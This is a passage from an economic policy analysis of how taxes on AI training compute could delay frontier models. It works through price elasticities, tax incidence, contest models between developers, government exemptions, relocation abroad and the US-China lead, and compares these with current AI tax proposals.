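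The difference between the first two groups is more believable. Large cloud companies pay for most data centres with their own cash. The second group borrows heavily, and its investors expect returns of around 11% to 19%, so a 15.6% cost increase can eliminate the gain from a project. A frontier developer that depends on new funding, as OpenAI does, may therefore respond more strongly to a cost increase than Google.

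Other forecasts take their elasticity from outside sources. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) starts from a published estimate of 1.3 for information and communications technology and lowers it to 1.15, because businesses tend to respond less to price changes than consumers do. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes only 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, partly because compute and electricity costs are a small share of the value of AI services. That argument is weaker for a developer that spends 40% of its budget on R&D compute.

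### What tax breaks do to equipment purchases

Governments have often changed how they tax machinery, which lets economists study price changes that weren't caused by a shortage. An investment tax credit, for example, lets a company subtract part of a machine's price from its tax bill. *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee, 1997) found that a 10% credit raised the price of equipment by 3.5% to 7%, so a large part of the subsidy went to the companies that made the machines. The price increase lasted several years and was largest for equipment with long order backlogs.

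Goolsbee estimated that the elasticity of supply was about 1 in the short run, meaning that a 1% higher price led suppliers to offer about 1% more equipment. The elasticity of demand was above 1. This could explain why earlier studies had found so little response to tax credits, since buyers cared about price but the price they paid had hardly fallen.

*Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) disputes this. It finds no link between tax credits and equipment prices after accounting for changes in equipment makers' own costs, which often coincided with the credits. If that is right, buyers got most of the subsidy, and their weak response is better evidence that they were insensitive to price.

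A large response to a temporary tax break may be mostly a change in when companies buy equipment. *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, by House and Shapiro, examines US tax laws of 2002 and 2003. The first let companies deduct 30% of the cost of certain equipment immediately and the rest over the usual number of years. House and Shapiro argue that buyers of very long-lived equipment will move a purchase forward or back for even a small saving, because a machine that lasts for decades is worth nearly the same if it arrives a year earlier. Google expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years and data centres 7 to 40, so a temporary compute tax would probably delay data centre construction more than chip purchases.

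US companies can now deduct the full cost of much equipment at once. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would end this for new data centres, on the grounds that companies would build them anyway. But the tax break is small relative to the equipment's price. At an income tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 10%, a profitable company that had to spread the deduction over five equal yearly instalments, starting immediately, would lose about 3.5% of the purchase price. Even if companies kept building as before without the tax break, we would learn little about how they would respond to a 100% tax.

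### Virginia's tax exemption

Virginia doesn't charge sales tax on equipment for large data centres. To qualify, an operator must generally invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. Wingfield (2026) reports in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* that operators made $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the exemption helped make Virginia the largest data-centre market in the Western Hemisphere.

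This seemingly enormous response to a sales tax of only 5–6% concerns where companies build data centres. A company choosing between Virginia and Ohio has already decided to build one, so if the exemption brings it to Virginia, the state gains a data centre and the world's supply of compute stays the same. The elasticity of location can therefore be huge even if the elasticity of total compute is close to zero.

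The exemption also covers equipment for any kind of computing, so the $33.2 billion includes machines that store photographs or run company websites. A developer in California can train on chips in Virginia. If Virginia had abolished the exemption in 2026, as its legislators considered doing, the result would have been good evidence about relocation, but not about whether developers train.

### Replacing compute with researchers

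A developer facing higher compute prices could hire more researchers and have them design experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace compute. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, chip rental prices, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

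Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff falls when compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to wages. In their basic model σ is 2.58, so developers can easily substitute one for the other. Their other model assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and there σ is about zero, which means that more staff are useless without more compute.

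A standard formula converts σ into the price elasticity of R&D compute:

ε = (1 − s) × σ + s × η

Here s is compute's share of R&D costs, and η is the percentage by which a developer cuts its research when research becomes 1% more expensive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, probably for training, were 55% of its R&D costs in 2025. Assuming η is 1, the price elasticity is 1.7 in the basic model and 0.55 in the other model.

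The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests that developers give teams random amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

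It may also be getting harder for developers to replace compute, because AI agents now do part of the research and a broad tax would cover the agents' compute too.

### Who bears the tax when chips are scarce

All of these elasticities describe the response to the price that buyers pay, including tax. Suppliers may absorb part of the tax by lowering their own prices. *A Novel IaaS Tax Model as Leverage Towards Green Cloud Computing* (2025) explains the general rule for cloud computing, which is that whichever side responds less to price bears more of the tax. For a small tax:

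buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With Goolsbee's supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 1.3, buyers bear 43% of the tax. If the supply of chips is completely fixed, they bear none of it.

Suppose, for example, that every available chip is rented out at $2 an hour and the government taxes all computing at $1 an hour. If owners kept their price at $2, buyers would pay $3 in total and want fewer chips, leaving some idle. Owners would rather rent those chips out for less than earn nothing, so they cut their price to $1, and every chip is in use again. Buyers still pay $2 including the tax, and do as much training as before.

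The tax could go much higher without idling any chips. In the earlier example of an owned chip, power and upkeep cost $2,000 a year, or about 29 cents an hour. Owners would keep a chip running as long as they received at least that much, so the tax could rise to about $1.71 an hour, nearly 600% of the 29 cents the owner would receive.

A developer that owns its chips, or has signed a long contract at a fixed price, can't pass the tax back in this way. It would lose money, but because the tax is the same for every use of its chips, it would have little reason to switch them from training to something else.

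Supply is fixed only for a while, because lower rents would eventually discourage new data centres and chip production. This could take some time, since Nvidia has $390 billion in supply commitments, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). With that much on order, Nvidia has good reason to cut its prices to sell it all, and it has plenty of room to do so because it charges four times production cost.

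#### A tax on training alone

A tax that exempts inference reduces training more than one that covers both, because owners can switch chips from training to inference. When training becomes more expensive, developers do less of it, and owners offer the unused chips to companies that run finished models. Chip rents fall until those companies have rented all the unused chips.

The lower rents also make training cheaper, which offsets part of the tax's effect. The size of this offset depends on the share of the world's compute that the tax covers. This table assumes a fixed supply, a 100% tax, an elasticity of 1 in every use and fivefold growth in training compute.

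| Share of all compute taxed | Fall in suppliers' price | Fall in taxed compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 49% | 5 months |
| 25% | 12.5% | 43% | 4.2 months |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 3 months |
| 100% | 50% | none | none |

A narrow tax probably belongs in the first row, since final training runs use a small share of all compute. The second row may fit a broad tax better. The top five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If about half of their compute went to R&D, the tax would cover no more than a quarter of the world's AI compute.

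Some developers that cut R&D could use the freed chips for inference. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic could have done about 76% more inference by halving its R&D compute. Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference in half a year, so the same move would have multiplied its inference by eleven. It would almost certainly have had to give up most of the chips instead.

A training tax would therefore make AI cheaper to use, at least for a year or two. That helps if the only concern is the capability of new models, but it would speed up any harm from wide use. It would also bring developers more customers, whose payments could help finance the next model.

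### A range for the elasticity

For a price change that lasts several years, an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.5 is reasonable. The low end is close to the result for researchers who can't replace compute, and a little below CCIA's forecast for large cloud companies. The high end is CCIA's forecast for all builders, which includes relocation. ITIF's 1.15 and Goolsbee's estimate of more than 1 are consistent with this range, but neither is about AI developers. An elasticity of 1 is still a sensible middle value, though the evidence for it is thin.

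In the first year, 0 to 0.5 is more likely. Developers will already have signed contracts and planned their runs, and Amazon's response to memory prices was close to zero.

The delay is proportional to the elasticity, so the highest elasticity in the range gives a delay three times as long as the lowest. The table assumes fivefold growth and no change in suppliers' prices.

| Elasticity | Delay from a 10% tax | Delay from a 100% tax | Delay from a 400% tax | Rate needed for a six-month delay |
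|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 weeks | 2.6 months | 6 months | 400% |
| 1 | 3.1 weeks | 5.2 months | 12 months | 124% |
| 1.5 | 4.6 weeks | 7.8 months | 18 months | 71% |

The uncertainty is greater for a government that chooses a delay first and then works out the tax rate, because the rate needed for a six-month delay ranges from 71% to 400%. The estimates in the 400% column are also the least reliable, since the price rises that buyers faced in 2026 were mostly 30% or less.

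If chip supply is fixed and a 100% broad tax covers a quarter of all compute, the delay it causes drops to between 2 and 6.4 months. With a first-year elasticity of 0.2, the delay would be less than a month.

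## How rivals and governments change the required rate

A developer that pays a tax alone falls behind its rivals, but it may lose very little if they pay the same tax. The break-even and delay rates calculated so far treat rivals' plans as fixed, so a model of a simple contest between developers is needed to show this difference.

### A contest over compute

Suppose two equal developers compete for a prize, W, the extra profit from having the best model. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of their combined compute. Economists call this a Tullock contest. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) gives the general form, which raises each side's spending to some power before comparing the two. The simple shares used here correspond to a power of 1.

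Let x be what a developer spends on compute before tax, y what its rival spends, and t the tax rate. The developer's expected profit is:

W × x ÷ (x + y) − (1 + t) × x

Another dollar of compute raises its chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)², so it keeps buying until:

W × y ÷ (x + y)² = 1 + t

If both developers pay the tax, they buy the same amount, and the condition becomes:

x = W ÷ (4 × (1 + t))

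The tax cuts each developer's compute to 1 ÷ (1 + t) of what it would have been, which is an elasticity of 1. But each developer still spends W ÷ 4 in total, has an even chance of winning, and expects a profit of W ÷ 4. The same holds for any larger number n of equal developers, each of which expects a profit of W ÷ n² at any tax rate.

If only one developer pays, its rival buys until W × x ÷ (x + y)² = 1. Dividing one condition by the other gives y ÷ x = 1 + t, so the taxed developer's chance of winning is:

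x ÷ (x + y) = 1 ÷ (2 + t)

At a 100% tax, that is one third.

The table uses a prize of $40 billion. At that prize, with no tax, the illustrative developer and an equal rival would each do best by spending $10 billion on R&D compute.

| | Developer's compute | Rival's compute | Developer's chance of winning | Developer's expected profit | Rival's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10 billion | $10 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
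| 100% tax on both | $5 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 100% tax on the developer alone | $4.4 billion | $8.9 billion | 33% | $4.4 billion | $17.8 billion |

The tax on both developers has no net cost to them because most of each developer's spending cancels out the other's. Each spends $5 billion less on chips and pays the government $5 billion instead. The tax on one developer costs it more than half its expected profit. It also slows the industry less, cutting total compute by a third instead of a half.

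The size of the penalty depends on how much a lead improves a developer's odds of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest over arrival dates in which a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with half its rival's compute is about five months behind. A 100% tax on one developer alone would then lower its chance of winning to 40%, rather than 33%. Gan chose the 2.5 figure so that the model would reproduce an assumed level of research spending, so it isn't a measurement. A tax on all developers leaves the odds unchanged in Gan's model too, because it delays everyone by the same number of months.

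### Where the contest model fails

The developers in this model can always respond to a tax by buying less compute, so no tax rate makes them quit. In practice, an AI model may need a minimum amount of compute to be worth selling. Suppose that minimum costs $10 billion. Neither developer can then shrink its programme, so a shared tax comes out of their profits. Each has an even chance of winning $40 billion, so its expected winnings are $20 billion and its break-even tax rate is 100%.

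Once one developer quits, the other is certain to get the whole $40 billion, so its break-even rate rises to 300%. A tax of between 100% and 300% on both developers would therefore make one quit and leave the other to train the model.

It's unclear whether having fewer rivals would slow down the rest. If one of the three equal developers in the original contest left, each of the other two would raise its compute from $8.9 billion to $10 billion, although the total would fall from $26.7 billion to $20 billion. In Gan's main scenario, however, going from three companies to two reduces the share of compute each puts into capability research from 50% to 11%.

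The prize may also shrink if the tax makes every model weaker, since customers might pay less for weaker models. Developers would then lose money even under a shared tax with no minimum.

#### Losses when a rival wins

So far, losing the contest has meant winning nothing. But a developer may also lose existing customers if a rival wins, or its founders may consider the rival dangerous. If this loss is L, competing gives the developer an even chance of both winning W and avoiding L, so the programme is worth half of W + L. If L is $20 billion, the programme is worth $30 billion, and the break-even rate with a $10 billion minimum rises from 100% to 200%. If L is $80 billion, the rate is 500%.

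With a loss that large, whether a shared tax works depends on what the developers expect of each other. A 400% tax, for example, raises the cost of each programme to $50 billion. If both developers train, each can expect to lose $70 billion. A developer that quit alone would lose $80 billion, so each keeps training if it expects the other to. If both quit, neither loses anything or has a reason to restart, because even an uncontested prize of $40 billion wouldn't cover the cost.

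*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of two companies that risk a shared disaster. When the risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each company keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too. If the companies can see each other's decisions immediately, they stop at a certain level of technology. They may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each thinks the other is too likely to be a company that never stops.

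A tax gives a developer only limited reassurance that its rival will train less, because the developer knows the tax rate but not how its rival will respond. A cap would guarantee that the rival trained less, provided the government enforced it.

The threat of a worse disaster doesn't necessarily make rivals hold back. In Tan (2025), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of a disaster that would hurt both sides equally has no effect on when they act, because neither can escape it by holding back. Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets almost nothing, which seems too extreme for today's AI companies because they are often only months apart and customers can switch between them.

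Tan suggests making the winner share the prize. In the $40 billion contest with no extra loss, suppose the winner had to give $10 billion to the other developer, even if that developer had dropped out. Competing would then be worth $10 billion more than dropping out, which is the cost of the compute. The break-even rate would fall from 100% to zero, so even a small tax could persuade one of them to stop.

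### Why developers accept shared burdens more readily

In the original contest, a developer would rather have a 400% tax on everyone than a 10% tax on itself alone. The first leaves its expected profit at $10 billion, while the second reduces it to $9.1 billion. Minimum sizes make real shared taxes more harmful to developers than this, but AI companies' public statements show the same preference.

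In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote an earlier exchange at the World Economic Forum in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too.

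In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He wants limits on the rate of progress to come from coordination among companies in democratic countries, with government support, and then from talks with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

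#### The November training delay

The second essay also announced Anthropic's six-week training delay, meant to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted it. Anthropic therefore accepted a burden its rivals didn't share, which a developer interested only in profit would not have done in this contest.

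How large the burden was depends on what decides the contest. If the size of the final training run decides it, a six-week delay has the same effect as a tax of about 20% on one developer alone, which lowers that developer's chance of winning from 50% to about 45%. With a $40 billion prize, that costs the developer $1.8 billion in expected winnings. If dangerous capabilities decide it, the relevant delay is the two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, and the cost is closer to $110 million.

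A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay asks whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay might have barely set Anthropic back. Either way, the burden was small, so the delay doesn't show that a developer would unilaterally accept a heavy tax.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, while its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay it by 3.5 to 5 months.

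With fivefold annual growth in compute and an elasticity of 1, a tax of 13% delays training runs by four weeks, and a tax of 60% to 96% delays them by 3.5 to 5 months. The shared delay Anthropic is asking for is therefore equivalent to a tax roughly five to seven times as high as the equivalent for the delay it has taken on alone. This conversion is rough because a waiting period and a tax slow different parts of the work.

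#### Pledges and taxes

A shared burden doesn't have to come from a tax, but voluntary promises are fragile. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed and predicts that it won't slow the race. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

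In that model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Under the binding common rule that is best for the companies jointly, they take 69 months. These times depend on assumptions about risk, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down, but by less than the rule would require.

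A tax is harder to abandon than a pledge because every company has to pay for any extra compute it uses. But each company still needs to believe that its rivals are paying. Larsen and Dean propose that developers publish how they divide their compute and let independent auditors check the figures. This would make both a tax and a voluntary slowdown more credible.

### Governments that want the run to happen

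A government may tax training and still want particular models for purposes such as defence or staying ahead of another country. It can exempt those models from the tax, return the money to developers through contracts, or train the models itself. A developer's decision depends on the tax left after any exemptions and contract payments.

Suppose the illustrative developer faces a broad tax at its middle-case break-even rate of 200%, which adds $20 billion to its $10 billion programme. The government then exempts 30% of the compute as national-security work, which saves the developer $6 billion. It also signs a contract that pays $10 billion for access to the finished model and costs the developer $4 billion to fulfil, for a profit of $6 billion. The developer's net burden falls to $8 billion, or 80% of its compute costs, so it goes ahead.

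If e is the exempt share of compute, S the profit on government contracts that depend on the programme, and C the cost of compute, the remaining rate is:

t × (1 − e) − S ÷ C

The government would have to set the official rate at about 371% to bring the remaining rate back to 200%. Payments that the developer would receive anyway don't count.

The form of support also affects the size of the programme. An exemption for a fixed share of all compute lowers the tax on each additional dollar spent, but a fixed-price contract does not.

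| Support | Net burden on the planned programme | Tax on the last dollar of compute | Best size with an elasticity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200% | 200% | $3.3 billion |
| 30% of compute exempt | 140% | 140% | $4.2 billion |
| Contract with $6 billion of profit | 140% | 200% | $3.3 billion |

Both kinds of support are worth $6 billion on the planned programme. The contract makes the developer less likely to quit but still leaves it with a reason to train a smaller model, unless the government requires a model as capable as the one originally planned.

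No government seems to have exempted a developer from a compute tax or reimbursed one for it yet, so these figures are illustrative. The US exemption from chip tariffs for American data centres is the nearest precedent. Faivre and Cen also cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

#### Support for one developer

Exempting one developer makes a shared tax one-sided. If the government charges 100% but exempts the illustrative developer's rival, the illustrative developer's chance of winning drops to one third, the same as if the government had taxed it alone. A developer that expects its rivals to get exemptions has good reason to oppose the tax, even if it would have welcomed one that applied to everyone.

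Favouring one developer might still improve safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its competitors usually helps too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse. To use exemptions this way, a government would have to judge very accurately how careful each developer is.

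#### Models that the state trains

A tax can't deter the government that collects it. If a ministry ran the $10 billion programme itself, a 200% tax would move $20 billion from one public account to another. The government would still need chips and researchers, and it might struggle to hire people who could earn far more at a private company. But the tax could make hiring easier if it led private developers to cut back. To stop such a programme, the government would have to decide not to run it or agree with other countries to limit it.

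### Training abroad

Faivre and Cen warn that companies could respond to an AI tax by moving data centres, model training, intellectual property or reported profits to countries with lower taxes. A developer moves its final run abroad when the move costs less than staying and paying. With the logarithmic value curve used earlier, staying under a narrow tax costs the illustrative developer $1 billion × ln(1 + t). If moving the run would cost an extra $800 million, the rate at which it moves is:

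t = e^0.8 − 1 = 123%

A rate of 123% is far below the developer's narrow break-even rate of 1,900%, so the training run would still take place, but the government would lose the tax revenue. If another country paid $600 million of the moving costs to attract the run, the 123% rate would drop to 22%.

A broad tax is harder to escape because the developer would have to move its experiments as well. If moving the whole $10 billion programme cost an extra $10 billion, the relocation rate under the same formula would be 172%, still below the middle break-even rate of 200%.

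These costs are invented. The real costs would probably be high at first, because the developer would need a foreign data centre with enough chips, and a tax announced only a few months ahead would leave little time to find one. Over several years, the developer could plan new capacity around the tax. The US could also block exports of the most advanced chips, although a developer might already have access to some abroad.

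Taxing American developers wherever they train would remove most of the advantage of moving training runs abroad, but foreign developers could continue training without paying the tax.

### How much of a lead the tax uses up

When only one country taxes its developers, they are in the position of the lone taxed company in the contest. China is the most important rival for the US. The larger the American lead, the longer the US can delay its own models before Chinese ones overtake them.

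Estimates of that lead vary. AI Futures Project put it at about four to eight months in August 2026, while Amodei says it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. It is also unclear whether the lead is growing or shrinking. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) described Chinese advances in July that were putting pressure on American companies. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

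This table shows the constant tax that would delay American models by the full length of each lead if China did not slow down at all. It assumes an elasticity of 1 and fivefold growth in training compute. The broad rates also assume that the tax eventually slows algorithmic progress as much as compute growth, while the narrow rates assume that it doesn't affect algorithmic progress.

| Lead | Where the figure comes from | Broad tax | Narrow tax |
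|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AI Futures Project, low end | 71% | 160% |
| 6 months | Amodei, low end | 124% | 318% |
| 8 months | AI Futures Project, high end | 192% | 574% |
| 9 months | Ahmed, upper limit | 234% | 756% |
| 12 months | Amodei, high end | 400% | 1,650% |

On the AI Futures Project's estimates, a broad tax would therefore use up America's lead over China before it reached the illustrative developer's break-even rate of 200%. A government that wanted to keep the lead would have to stop raising the tax while training was still profitable for the developer. If the elasticity were only 0.5, using up an eight-month lead would take a broad tax of about 755%, but only because the same tax would slow American developers less.

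A constant tax reduces the lead once, while a tax that keeps rising continues to reduce it. If the rate rose fast enough to set American developers back another six months from their old path each year, a lead of 4 to 8 months would be gone in 8 to 16 months.

#### Developers that copy the leaders

Slowing American developers would also slow the Chinese companies that copy them, because weaker American models would give them less to copy. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and can use algorithms that Americans discovered. They may also steal model weights.

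AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, even though the American lead is only four to eight months. These figures imply that, without new American models to learn from, Chinese developers would advance at one third to two thirds of the normal American pace. A six-month American delay would then reduce the lead by two to four months.

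At that slower Chinese pace, American developers could fall about 12 months behind their old path before China caught up. A broad tax would have to be about 400%, rather than 71% to 192%, to use up the lead. The 400% estimate is probably too high, because a tax slows American developers without stopping them, so Chinese companies would still have some new models to copy.

The more Chinese developers copy American models, the more a slowdown by American developers will slow them too. Ahmed's article attributes China's difficulties partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If the crackdown works, the American lead should grow, but slowing American developers will do less to slow Chinese ones.

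Even without a tax, theft could also erase the US lead. AI Futures Project considers American companies' security too weak to keep out a determined state, so China might obtain very advanced models soon after the US trains them. Slowing down while improving security could leave the US with a larger lead when it matters most. Anthropic gave better security as one of its main reasons for the November delay. A tax doesn't give developers this reason to protect their models, but it could give them time to do so.

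#### Measuring the lead in compute

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a lead of a few months is the wrong measure. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the 3.5-fold advantage would let the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

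A broad 100% tax with an elasticity of 1 would reduce the American company's 3.5-fold advantage in R&D compute to 1.75-fold. If research speed kept the same relation to compute, the company would still work about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. A 250% tax would leave the two companies with equal R&D compute. On this view, a fairly heavy tax could eliminate the current US lead in models and still leave the US able to regain it.

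The US would also keep the chips that its developers stopped using for research. Those chips could serve customers in the meantime, and the government could cut the tax if China came too close to catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China.

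China could offset some of America's compute advantage by putting a larger share of its compute into one project, while American companies divide theirs between competing programmes. The advantage would also shrink if export controls failed. And having more chips doesn't guarantee a better model than everyone else's, because a rival could steal the leading one.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a similar, tenfold advantage and estimates that current safety proposals would affect the race by only 1% to 2%. That conclusion doesn't extend to a large compute tax, because a broad tax of 100% would halve R&D compute at an elasticity of 1, a much greater burden than those proposals would impose.

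#### Taxing both countries

Even by the more generous estimates, a tax in one country would gain limited time. AI Futures Project expects domestic measures to gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades. Lifland thinks reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, so some agreement with China is probably necessary. felipecalerof sees a wider lead and an international deal as the two ways to make an American slowdown workable.

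China might also slow down without a formal agreement, because it has its own reasons to want AI development to be safe. If both countries taxed their developers equally, neither would gain an advantage from the tax, just as in the contest between two companies. But each government could secretly exempt its developers, refund the tax or train models itself. Equal tax rates would therefore offer little assurance unless each country could check the other's compute use.

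## Comparing the required rate with taxes meant to raise revenue

The main AI taxes that American legislators have passed or proposed would add between nothing and about 4% to the price of training compute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments, including taxes on data centres, chips, data and AI products. None of the 34 is specific to training, but several would still tax it, because developers train models in the same kind of data centre they use to serve customers.

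The conversions below assume that a chip-hour costs $2 before tax and that the developer bears the whole tax. In a shortage, chip owners would probably absorb some of it.

### Virginia's electricity tax and the Salinas bill

Virginia was the first state to tax the electricity that data centres use. Its rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), from July 2026 to June 2028. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts. The tax on an hour of computing is then:

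1.4 × $0.011 = $0.0154

This tax is 0.77% of the $2 price of a chip-hour. For the illustrative developer's $1 billion final run, which takes 500 million chip-hours, it comes to $7.7 million. For a newer chip that draws 2 kilowatts and rents for $4 an hour, the tax would be 0.55% of the rental price.

Developers can avoid the tax by training in another state, but not by building their own power plants, because it applies whoever supplies the electricity (KPMG, 2026). According to Wingfield, Virginia caps its collections at $600 million a year, which it would reach at 54.5 billion kWh, or about 6.2 gigawatts used continuously all year. Once collections reach the cap, another training run in Virginia doesn't increase them.

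Andrea Salinas, a Democratic US representative from Oregon, has proposed a similar tax for the whole country. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge 1 cent per kWh at every data centre with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt, whatever the computing is for. That would add 0.7% to the price of training compute. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kWh of taxed electricity. A developer training in Virginia would owe both taxes, which together would add about 1.5%.

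Electricity is such a small part of the cost of computing that an electricity tax would have to be very high to raise that cost much. Doubling the price of a chip-hour would take a tax of $1.43 per kWh, which is 143 times the rate in the Salinas bill.

### Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, wants to tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators, meaning their revenue before costs. An August white paper by the committee's Democratic staff proposes a "low single-digit rate" but gives no exact figure. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), which announced the draft legislation in October, doesn't give one either. Critics have used 3% and 4% in their examples.

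At 3%, an operator that wants to keep $2 an hour after tax has to charge $2 ÷ 0.97, or $2.06. The tax therefore adds 3.1% to the price of training compute. A 1% rate would add 1%, and a 4% rate would add 4.2%.

A company that trains in its own data centre has no receipts from the training, so the white paper proposes estimating what they would have been. For the largest operators, and for data centres that mostly serve one very large customer, the tax would apply to actual receipts or a "deemed minimum", whichever is greater. The minimum includes part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as electricity and wages, and a profit markup. The chip in the earlier example costs its owner about $1.71 an hour before any return on the money invested, so a 17% markup would give deemed receipts of $2. Google would then owe about as much on its own training as a developer that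 rents. The white paper's example of a very large customer is one that spends at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. The illustrative developer spends five times that on R&D compute alone.

The white paper leaves open how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, so a developer might escape the tax by training abroad. The tax does cover data centres in space if their customers are in the US.

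#### Losing tax breaks

Wyden would also end the immediate deduction for new data-centre equipment, which is worth about 3.5% of the purchase price to a profitable company on the assumptions used earlier. Buying the example chip accounts for $10,000 of its $14,000 yearly cost, so losing the deduction adds about 2.5% to the cost of computing after income tax. A deductible compute tax would have to be about 3.2% to cost the company as much. Wyden's whole package might therefore cost a profitable owner of new chips about as much as a 6% compute tax. The October draft would also remove research tax credits for data centres, which could raise that figure.

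Senator Mark Warner's bill would remove the same deduction for any data centre that devotes at least 20% of its use to developing or running AI, unless the building meets a high environmental standard. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) estimate that this would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. Most of the money would come early, and by 2034 the government would be collecting less than under current law because companies would be claiming the deductions that the bill had postponed.

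### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

A bill from Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, would tax AI companies and spend the money on creating jobs. It would tax either the value of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, or revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% of token value and 3% of revenue when unemployment is 5% or less. Both rates rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill measures unemployment by U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work.

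In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar explained that taxing the higher of the two prevents companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. The revenue calculation will usually be higher. The token calculation exceeds it only when tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue they bring in, as might happen with a free chatbot.

Whether the bill taxes training directly depends on which tokens count. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to the tokens that companies sell, which would exclude training. PRIA refers to tokens "processed", which could include those a model reads during training, although PRIA says the bill excludes some research uses. Counting training tokens would make little difference for an ordinary final run. If the run processes 50 trillion tokens worth $1 per million, the 2% tax is $1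 million, or 0.1% of the illustrative developer's $1 billion. The effect could be larger for generated training data. If tokens sell for twice what they cost to produce, a 2% tax on their value is 4% of that cost.

#### What the taxes take from a model's earnings

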